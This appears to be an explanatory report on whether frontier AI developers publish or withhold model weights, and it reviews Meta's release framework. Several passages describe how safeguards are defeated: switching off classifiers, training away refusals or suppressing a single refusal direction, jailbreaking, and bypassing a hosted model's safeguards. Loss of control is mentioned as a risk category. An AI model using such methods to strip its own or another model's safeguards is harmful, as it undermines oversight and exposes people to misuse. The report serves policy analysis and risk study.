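# How likely frontier AI developers are to withhold the weights of their most capable models

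## What it means to withhold a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A developer that withholds the weights keeps them on its own servers or a partner's, though it may still let the public use the model through a website or an app. A developer that publishes them lets anyone download a working copy of the model. AI companies have done both. Unlike most product decisions, publishing weights can't be reversed, because the company can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

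Today's language models are neural networks, which consist of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. Each weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. Training consists of repeatedly feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone with the file and enough computer chips to run the model has most of what that money bought.

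### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

Claude Fable 5.2, made by the US company Anthropic, is a hosted model. Users send questions to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive only its answers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its weights and run it on hardware they choose. Many people without suitable hardware will still use an open-weight model through a server, which can belong to any company that has downloaded the weights.

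Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to a model. They range from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat applications and APIs (interfaces through which other software sends the model requests), to releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Hosted fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and OpenAI has let customers do this to GPT-5 without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines, a US developer, sells a similar service, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes that the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. Weights are withheld if the public cannot download them, so hosted fine-tuning counts as withholding, and so does giving the weights only to a few vetted partners.

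People often call open-weight models "open source", and the industry relies on the comparison. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the programmers of the 1980s whose freely shared code now supports most of the internet. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), 235 companies signed it. Open weights can be copied and modified, as open source code can. But a programmer writes source code as text that another can follow line by line, while weights are numbers set by training that nobody can read that way.

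Rebuilding a model from scratch would require its training data and training code, which most companies don't release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None includes the description of training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source.

Licences for released weights also differ. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts DeepSeek's permissive licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, with Kimi K3's, which requires large companies to sign a separate agreement if they sell access to the model. Courts have tested few of these terms, and a licence doesn't stop people who are willing to break it.

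### What a developer gives up by publishing

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them, alter them, run them on any machine and pass them on, all without the developer's knowledge. The developer can do very little after release, which is why, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), everything it does beforehand matters so much.

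Hosts commonly place filters called classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, between the user and the model. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of the weights themselves. Further training can remove that too, and researchers have not settled how difficult developers can make the removal.

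Withholding the weights also lets a developer monitor how its model is used. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get round the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A developer has no such record of a copy running on someone else's hardware, and no account to close. A host can check who its customers are, limit how much they use and ban those who misbehave, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone access at once.

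Losing the ability to ban accounts matters even where most users lack the skill to tamper with a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip out the safeguards and post the altered model for ordinary users to download and run as it is. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

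Hosts can also repair or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way.

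Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, having learned of a method for bypassing the model's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic thought the order unjustified but complied. It could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for every customer that same day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier against the reported method, the government lifted its order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. A company that hosts its model can therefore withdraw it worldwide within a day and restore it with changes within three weeks, and a government with authority over the company can make it do so. If the weights had been public, the order could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

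### Why release is one-way

Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a model's files. Bengio and colleagues think deletion is a significant barrier to casual misuse. It does little to stop a motivated person, who needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Publishing a corrected version doesn't help much either, since nobody has to adopt it and the flawed one still works.

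A company can turn a hosted model into an open-weight model at any time, as Tse and colleagues observe, but it can never do the reverse. A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can therefore keep both options open by waiting. Published weights will still be in circulation when people have better methods for fine-tuning them and better tools to connect them to, so a test on release day may understate what the weights will eventually make possible.

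While a developer delays releasing a model, users go without its benefits. Some developers try to reduce this loss by releasing models in stages. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights was the only step it could not have reversed.

Withholding a model's weights does not fully protect its capabilities. Thieves could steal the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025. Competitors can also reproduce some of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The competitor sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers.

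Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier. (The frontier here means the highest capability reached by any publicly available model.) Microsoft and its co-signatories defend distillation as an ordinary technique for improving models. On either view, if a company withholds a model's weights but sells access to it, rivals can still use the model's outputs to train their own.

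### What users and researchers gain

The simplest benefit of having a model's weights is privacy, because a hospital or bank that runs the model on its own machines sends no records to the developer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) singles out health care and finance as fields where this matters. A local copy also works without an internet connection. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone.

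Being able to adapt a model matters most to people large companies have little commercial reason to serve. A developer who has the weights can fine-tune the model for a minority language, or for a narrow job such as drafting legal documents, without anyone's approval. Hosted fine-tuning allows part of this, but only on the host's terms and while the host keeps the service running.

Some research on how models reach their outputs requires direct access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not give. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model published in January 2025, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Thinking Machines cites another result that depended on open weights, in which researchers found that they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single direction in its internal activity. The result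 showed safety researchers how shallow refusal training is, but it also showed everyone else how to undo it.

Independence from the supplier is harder to value until something goes wrong. The customers who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June had not caused the loss and could do nothing about it, whereas a company with its own copy of an open-weight model would have kept working. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware, found that members valued this stability, as well as control over their data. Some also saw being able to remove a model's safeguards as a benefit.

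Developers find it hard to compromise between releasing and withholding weights because published weights let criminals as well as clinics adapt the model. The largest models need a lot of hardware and expertise to run, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to commit most of the misuse at the frontier. The same requirements keep many of the intended beneficiaries from running those models themselves.

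### Three questions about withholding

People who ask whether AI companies will keep their weights private may have any of three things in mind.

The frontier question is whether the world's strongest model will stay hosted. "Strongest" must mean strongest among models that the public can use in some form. If unreleased models counted, the answer would nearly always be yes, because companies test new models privately before releasing them. The developer question is whether each company withholds its own best model, wherever that model ranks. The danger question is whether every model above a fixed level of dangerous ability stays private, regardless of its rank or developer.

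An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, build models that are scored on a scale of dangerous ability. A model that scores 100 or more can give a determined amateur real help with a biological weapon.

| Company | What it does with its strongest model | Score in year one | Score in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Withholds the weights | 95 | 130 |
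| Birch | Publishes the weights | 80 | 110 |
| Cedar | Withholds the weights | 60 | 90 |

In year one, the strongest model is private, two of the three companies withhold their best models, and nobody can download a model that scores above 100, if only because none exists. By year two, no company has changed its policy, but anyone can download a model that scores 110, so the answer to the danger question has changed. The other two answers are the same, because Alder still leads and withholds its best model, and two of the three companies still withhold theirs.

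In the example, the same policy also has different effects for different developers. By withholding its weights in year two, Alder keeps the abilities between 110 and 130 out of general circulation. Cedar keeps out nothing on this scale by withholding its own, because anyone who can't get Cedar's weights can use Birch's better ones. The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If Birch had published a model scoring 98 in year one, the world's strongest model would have been open to all, but every model would still have been below the danger line.

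Developers' own release rules sometimes mix the question of whether a model is at the frontier with the question of whether it is dangerous. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses a fixed "red line", such as a given level of biological risk. They also scale testing to how a model compares with the closed frontier, with lighter testing for models well below it. But if the frontier is far past a red line, a model well below the frontier can still be past that line too.

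Thinking Machines judged the release of its Inkling models, which were not at the frontier, mainly by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of open-weight models already available. It concluded that the added risk would not be material. This test is reasonable for a single release, but each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, and Bengio and colleagues warn that increases that look acceptable individually can compound. Several companies could each pass the test while their releases together raise the risk above any fixed limit.

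As of 3 December 2026, the strongest publicly available model, Claude Fable 5.2, was hosted. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the hosted frontier. Developers are divided over whether to publish the weights of their strongest models. Developers and governments share no standard for when a model's weights are too dangerous to publish.

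## Which developers have released their strongest models

Of thirteen leading AI developers, seven publish the weights of their strongest model, five publish only those of weaker models, and Anthropic publishes none. The table shows each developer's status in early December 2026. As before, "strongest" covers only models the public can use.

| Developer | Strongest public model | Weights downloadable? | Best open-weight model |
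|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov 2026) | No | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov 2026) | No | gpt-oss-120b (Aug 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 4 series (autumn 2026) | No | Gemma 4 (2026) |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full (Oct 2026) | No | Muse Spark Open (Oct 2026) |
| xAI | Grok 4 series (2025–26) | No | Grok 2.5 (Aug 2025) |
| Alibaba | Qwen Max series (2026) | No | Qwen3.5 (Feb 2026) |
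| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (autumn 2026) | Yes | The same (weights Nov 2026) |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 (Aug 2026) | Yes | The same |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 series (2026) | Yes | The same |
| Amazon | Ergo (Dec 2026) | Yes | The same |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Yes | The same |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 (Oct 2026) | Yes | The same |
| Reflection | Beam (Oct 2026) | Yes | The same |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Moonshot AI describe their releases on their own sites. For Z.AI, Nvidia, Mistral and Reflection, the clearest evidence is a comparison sorting thirteen models into open and closed weights, which Amazon (2026) published when it launched Ergo. The xAI and Alibaba rows are the least certain. Alibaba has published many Qwen models while keeping its top "Max" versions on its own servers, and its range changes every few months.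 xAI promised to publish a newer model than Grok 2.5 and may have done so.

Amazon's row also relies on an inference that Ergo is its strongest model, because the company compared Ergo with its rivals' models but not with its own hosted Nova models. The inference is very likely correct, since Ergo beat the previous generation of OpenAI and Anthropic flagships on Amazon's private test tasks. If a Nova model were stronger, the count would fall from seven to six.

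A "yes" in the table can come with conditions. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), products that use Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse", and companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate licence. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers may train other models on them. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion, according to Lambert's October lecture.

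### Where the releasers rank

The count of seven in thirteen depends heavily on which developers are included. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Xiaomi also publish weights, and adding them would probably raise the share of developers that release their strongest models. Lambert notes that until the middle of October 2026, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one.

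The four companies with the very strongest models, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, all withhold the weights of their best model. On 1 September, according to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index were all closed and the next four were all open. Meta has since joined the leaders with Muse Wonder, which Lambert ranks behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

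The gap between hosted and open-weight models varies with the task. Raschka gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 368 on an index meant for comparing models over time, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. In Amazon's comparison, Fable 5.2 outscored Kimi K3.1 Pro on ten of twelve tests. It led by only 65.2 to 63.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, but by 72.6 to 13.1 on Amazon's own test of very long tasks, where Ergo had the best open-weight score at 20.5. Amazon chose the tests and ran many of them itself, and Ergo leads the open-weight models on all three private tests. That bias would favour Ergo, yet it still finished far behind the hosted models on long tasks.

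Most of these companies release the weights of their best model, but the best model in the world can be used only on someone else's servers.

### Four patterns of release

Anthropic is the only one of the thirteen that never releases. It has not published the weights of any Claude model, old or small.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba release the weights of a model less capable than their best. Meta did this most visibly, because its two releases came three days apart. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as the company's most capable models, available only through its own services. On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as small enough to run on two desktop Macs.

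The American record in that title was real, but the model was some way behind Meta's own best. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as an earlier model under a new name, and Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder. The open-weights model was also weaker than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies had released two to three months earlier.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, but wants to continue offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

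An open model that is weaker than its developer's best can be older, smaller or both. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out fifteen months before GPT-6.2 Astra. Between July and early November 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper versions, none with open weights. Google designs its open Gemma models for modest hardware. xAI has published former flagships that newer models have overtaken.

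Moonshot AI, Z.AI, Mistral and Reflection publish the weights of their best models days or weeks after first announcing the models or offering paid access to them. Z.AI used the interval to finish its safety evaluations. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for less than three weeks before publishing its weights.

Amazon, DeepSeek and Nvidia release the weights of their best models without delay. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers could use Ergo through Amazon's cloud service from its launch on 1 December and could also download the weights from Hugging Face. Customers could also deploy Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is about half Ergo's size, on Amazon's cloud the day it came out.

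A developer that delays a release still counts as releasing its strongest model if that model is its best on the day the weights become public. Kimi K3.1 Pro met this standard, but Grok 2.5 did not, because xAI had moved on to Grok 4 by the time it published the older model.

How much withholding achieves depends on how long it lasts. A company that waits three weeks to release its best model barely delays public access, but one that waits until it has a better model to sell can delay it by a year or more.

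### How developers changed course

Few of these companies have kept to one pattern throughout. OpenAI has now used three.

The first well-known case of a developer withholding a model's weights was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (essentially its weights), which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially published only a version less than a tenth as large, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, came out in 2020 as a hosted service, and OpenAI never published its weights.

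Meta then became the main Western company publishing strong models. In February 2023 it gave the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights online. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 itself that July. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, its largest and best model, which anyone could download on launch day. By Raschka's measure, the model was 71 days behind the best hosted models.

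After DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, most of the important open-weight models were Chinese. Lambert's lecture includes a timeline of key releases. Six of the eight models listed before R1 came from Meta or the French company Mistral, while eight of the nine listed after it, up to August 2026, were Chinese.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and they were weaker than the models it was selling.

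In 2024, Meta's best model was open. Meta began rebuilding its AI work in the summer of 2025, and the Muse models it introduced in 2026 were initially hosted only. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model derived from Muse Spark, that August, and those of Muse Spark Open in October. It has not resumed releasing the weights of its best model.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, while the largest earlier Chinese models had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The next version took about three months. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company started from K3 and used much more computing in the later stages of training. A developer can thus follow a published model quickly with a stronger one, without training again from scratch.

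Amazon was the last to change its policy. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reported that Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, was the first open-weight model the company had developed itself. At the end of 2024, Meta released the weights of its best model, while Amazon kept its own models hosted. Two years later, the two companies had reversed these policies.

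### Promises to release

Several companies have announced that they would publish a model before doing so, which gives outsiders something to check.

Moonshot AI has the best record. It launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, and Hugging Face's countdown page, *Upcoming release* (2026), listed 27 July as the date for the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* confirmed the release of the weights, along with some of the software for running the model. Moonshot promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November and published them that day.

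Mistral and Reflection were slower to release their weights. By 17 October both had announced test scores for their new models without publishing the weights, and Lambert observed at the time that Meta had released a stronger model before either of them. By 1 December Amazon listed both models, Mistral Large 4 and Beam, as open-weight, so the weights came out at most six or seven weeks after 17 October.

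When Meta published Muse Glimmer in August, Wang said the company was preparing to publish Muse Spark 1.2 too. Meta published it about two months later.

In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would release an open-weight model within months. OpenAI first aimed for early summer but postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety testing, and published gpt-oss in August.

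xAI's record is harder to judge. Its founder, Elon Musk, said in February 2025 that the company would publish each model's weights once the next model was fully out, and that Grok 2 would follow within a few months. xAI published the weights of that model, by then called Grok 2.5, in August. Musk then promised Grok 3 in about six months, or around February 2026. Neither Lambert's timeline nor Amazon's comparison includes Grok 3, but this is weak evidence that xAI didn't keep the promise, because both also omit the Grok models it did publish.

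Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training, as the largest member of its open-weight Llama 4 family, and never published the weights. Meta had not given a release date, so it broke no specific commitment, but people who expected the weights because of the preview were wrong.

The promises that companies kept on time were mostly about models that were already finished, and Moonshot AI's also gave a specific date. Companies had trouble keeping vaguer promises about what they would do many months later, by which time they may have new rivals or managers. A countdown on a download page is good evidence that weights are coming, but a general commitment to publish old models is much weaker evidence.

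Statements of principle are even weaker evidence of what a developer will release. Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Kitson reported both remarks alongside the news that Meta was keeping Muse Wonder closed.

### What the record can predict

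The most consistent pattern in the record is that the developer with the strongest model withholds its weights. Raschka gives the lag at release for five flagship open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 405B to Ergo, and each trailed a hosted model by at least two months. For the next several months, the strongest publicly available model will most likely still be one whose weights are withheld. It is almost as likely that some company will release the weights of a model not far behind it, since several have done so in the past year and Moonshot AI did it twice in four months.

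It is much harder to predict what one of the seven releasing companies would do if it took the lead, because none of them has been in that position. Moonshot AI has published only as a challenger, and a challenger gives up less by publishing than a leader would, for commercial reasons covered later. Its past conduct is some evidence that it would keep publishing if it led, but its decisions to publish so far have all been easier ones.

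Meta's record is the closest to a test of whether companies withhold weights as they approach the frontier. Meta released the weights of its best model when it was a little behind and withheld those of its best model once it had nearly caught up, which fits that idea. But in between, it also changed its AI leadership and its whole approach, and it offered the first Muse models only as a hosted service before Wonder brought it level with the leaders. Because Meta changed several things at once, its record can't show which of them mattered.

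The thirteen companies watch one another closely, so their decisions should not be treated as thirteen separate pieces of evidence. In late 2026, after months in which Chinese models had dominated, four Western companies (Meta, Reflection, Mistral and Amazon) each released an open-weight model within about seven weeks of each other. A new law, a serious accident or one very successful release could push several companies in the same direction at once. A two-year forecast for a single company should therefore allow a substantial chance of a reversal, and a forecast for the whole group should allow for several companies reversing together.

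## Meta's written conditions for release

Meta published the weights of its best model in 2024 but withheld those of its best model in 2026. Between those decisions, it wrote down the conditions a model must meet before release. It adopted the first version, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with a longer version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

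Both versions of the framework deal only with catastrophic risks. The framework can forbid a release, but it doesn't require Meta to release a model that passes every test, because the company reserves the right to consider other factors in its final decision.

### How Meta rates a model

In Version 2, Meta starts with eight catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent: three in cybersecurity, three involving chemical or biological weapons, and two involving loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

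For each outcome, Meta's staff and outside experts write threat scenarios, which are chains of events that could lead to it. One biological outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with little or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group of such people gains enough scientific ability to do complex laboratory work.

Meta then works out which abilities a model would need in order to contribute to each scenario, and tests for them. Testers typically use a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it can do, including things it would normally refuse to do.

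The hacking tests are the most precise. Testers begin with simple puzzles, each with one target and few defences, and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta gives the model the lowest risk rating. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model high and doesn't deploy it until testers have given it harder tasks. The high rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model broke into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm.

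Meta uses three ratings. A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, and high if deploying it could. Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome. A model is critical if continued development alone could contribute that much, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the setting where it plans to deploy the model.

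Meta may deploy a moderate-risk model without special safeguards against these catastrophes. Before deploying a high-risk or critical-risk model, it must add safeguards and show that they reduce the risk to moderate. It may continue developing a critical-risk model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The decision to deploy depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working.

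Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk make these judgements. They assign the rating before safeguards are applied. Either can then approve the model, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards, although another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. In 2025 Meta left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team".

### What changed between the two versions

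| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario. Release. | Could not "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Deploy. |
| High | "Significant uplift", but not enough to carry out a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could "substantially contribute". Deploy with mitigations. |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Stop development. | Development could "substantially contribute", or deployment could "uniquely enable". Develop with mitigations. |
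| Risks covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

Replacing "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-rated models changes less in practice than the wording suggests. In 2025 Meta already planned to reduce such a model's risk to moderate, which would allow its release. Version 2 makes that route explicit. The change for critical models is larger, because Meta dropped a plain commitment to stop developing them and now allows itself to continue under conditions.

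As Meta loosened its restrictions on dangerous models, it also made models easier to classify as dangerous. In 2025 a model counted as uniquely enabling a threat scenario only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model that only matched a rival's could hardly meet that definition. In 2026 Meta dropped those words and made "substantially contribute" its main standard.

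Version 2 also changed what counts as a new danger. Both versions cover only outcomes that people can't already bring about with existing tools, but version 2 excludes general-purpose AI from those tools. This matters for open weights because, under the 2025 wording, Meta could have pointed to a dangerous open-weight model from another company and argued that its own added no marginal risk. Meta's published list of key changes doesn't mention this edit.

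The framework also now covers more models. In 2025 it applied only to models at or beyond the frontier, so a model somewhat behind the leaders could fall outside it however dangerous it was. Version 2 also covers any model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and any model likely to be as advanced as one that Meta has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

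Loss of control, which Meta has added to the risks it considers, is less of a reason than misuse to treat open-weight models differently from hosted ones. Meta considers such failures about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. On that view, keeping the weights private mainly protects against people who want to misuse a model.

Meta's stated attitude to openness changed over the same period. In the 2025 framework it wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", a phrase missing from version 2. Mark Zuckerberg argued at length for open release in 2024, but in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't say which models he meant or what being careful would involve.

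A year later he argued for openness again, writing in an August essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). The 2025 letter is best read as Meta reserving the right to withhold some models, and the company has since done so.

### How the same model can pass as a service and fail as a download

Meta applies the same three ratings to hosted and open-weight models, but in section 4 of version 2 it assumes different attackers. For a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune, it assumes the attacker can only send requests, though they may be skilled at jailbreaking (wording requests to get round the safeguards). For an open-weight model, or a hosted model that customers can fine-tune, it assumes the attacker can also train the model further.

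The possibility that an attacker could download a model's weights affects its risk rating as well as its safeguards. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, Meta's testers train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk if Meta hosts it and high risk if people can download it.

Suppose that a hypothetical model called Heron rates high in both forms, because without safeguards it could help a small group with the laboratory work described above. Meta gives an example of the standard it would apply to the safeguards: on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology requests, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks.

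| | Heron as a hosted service | Heron's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before safeguards | High | High |
| Safeguards Meta can rely on | Trained refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Trained refusals |
| What the attacker can do | Write clever requests | Write clever requests and retrain the model |
| Safe answers to plain requests (80% needed) | 97% | 97% |
| Safe answers under attack (40% needed) | 75% | 8% |
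| Residual risk | Moderate | High |
| Decision | May deploy | May not release |

Heron has the same abilities in both columns. It passes as a hosted service because its safeguards hold up well enough against people who can only send it requests. Once the weights are public, an attacker can switch off the classifiers and train away the refusals, leaving roughly the model that Meta originally rated high. To publish the weights, Meta would have to remove the dangerous knowledge or make the refusals survive retraining, which a later section examines.

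The text leaves Meta some room to reach a different answer. Safeguards have to withstand attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy and threat scenario", and Meta may consider an attacker's money and access to computing. The Heron scenario involves people with limited skills, so Meta could argue that they would never manage to retrain a very large model, and approve the release on that basis.

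The framework does not clearly rule out that argument, though it would be a poor one, because people with limited skills could download a copy that a more capable team had already altered.

### The release of Muse Spark Open

Meta has already applied the first column of that table to a model. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the original Muse Spark's residual risk acceptable for use within Meta AI, its hosted assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the next version reached the high threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta concluded that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area, and released the model on 9 July as a hosted service.

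When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, the new name for Muse Spark 1.2, it wrote that the model had received "additional safety post-training" because its weights would be public. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape how a model behaves. Meta reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and said the model met the thresholds for release.

In the announcement, Meta didn't give the model's rating before safeguards or say whether the safeguards still worked when testers trained the model further. Those two results decided Heron's case. Meta referred readers to the model card, a document published with the weights, for detailed results.

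Muse Spark Open probably started at high, because Muse Spark 1.1 was rated high in the earlier report and a newer version of the same model would normally be at least as capable. If so, Meta could have approved it under the April rules for one of three reasons. The extra training might have produced refusals that survive retraining, which would be a considerable technical achievement. It might instead have weakened the model's dangerous abilities. Or Meta might have decided that the attackers in its scenarios were unlikely to retrain a model with 816 billion parameters. The announcement is consistent with all three explanations, which have very different implications for safety.

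The April rules may also no longer have applied. In the announcement, Meta cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework," a name it had not used in April, and it may have changed the conditions along with the name.

Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights before the full evaluation report, which was listed as "available soon". This order is a problem whichever rules applied, because if outsiders find a serious mistake in the report, it will be too late to affect the release. Version 2 requires Meta to promptly update its published safety report when a change materially alters its earlier risk assessment, and it gives a move from closed to open release as an example. This wording arguably permits Meta to publish the update after the release, since "promptly" doesn't mean beforehand.

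Meta kept Muse Wonder hosted instead of releasing its weights. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

Kitson reported that Wang gave security and performance reasons for withholding Muse Wonder, but those reasons don't show that the model failed the framework's test for open release. Meta might have withheld it for commercial reasons even if it had passed, so the decision is weak evidence that the framework restrains the company.

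### How firmly the rules bind Meta

Much of the framework depends on terms that Meta can interpret as it likes. It gives no figure for "significant financial loss", and two careful people could disagree about whether a model was a "material factor" in an attack. Meta defended this in 2025 by arguing that the science of testing was too immature for definitive numbers, so experts, including outsiders where appropriate, had to weigh the evidence.

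Version 2 improves on the earlier version by including numbers, although Meta offers many of them as examples that it may revise. Some are also lenient. A model could meet the biological standard while giving unsafe answers to as many as 60% of dangerous requests under typical attacks. Under that standard, preventing misuse depends heavily on monitoring and account bans, which Meta can use only on a hosted model.

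Meta also assesses its own models. Safety teams from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the models, helped write the Muse Spark 1.1 report. Wang leads that division, oversees the evaluations and approves releases. Under the framework, no outside body can block a release.

Meta responds that several other people monitor its compliance. It brings in outside experts where it thinks this appropriate, publishes its results, gives its board a supervisory role and lets employees report breaches anonymously. It adds that publishing weights allows anyone to check its claims about a model. Hosted models don't allow this, but outsiders can only begin checking after the weights are released, which can't be undone.

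In September 2026, Zuckerberg said that each AI company was responsible for making sure its own technology was safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). His August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, had called "balance of power" the foundation of safety and warned against concentrating control of AI in the name of caution. This is a serious argument against giving one authority control of the technology, but a weaker one against letting an independent tester examine a model before its weights are released, since that power would not give the tester control over anything else.

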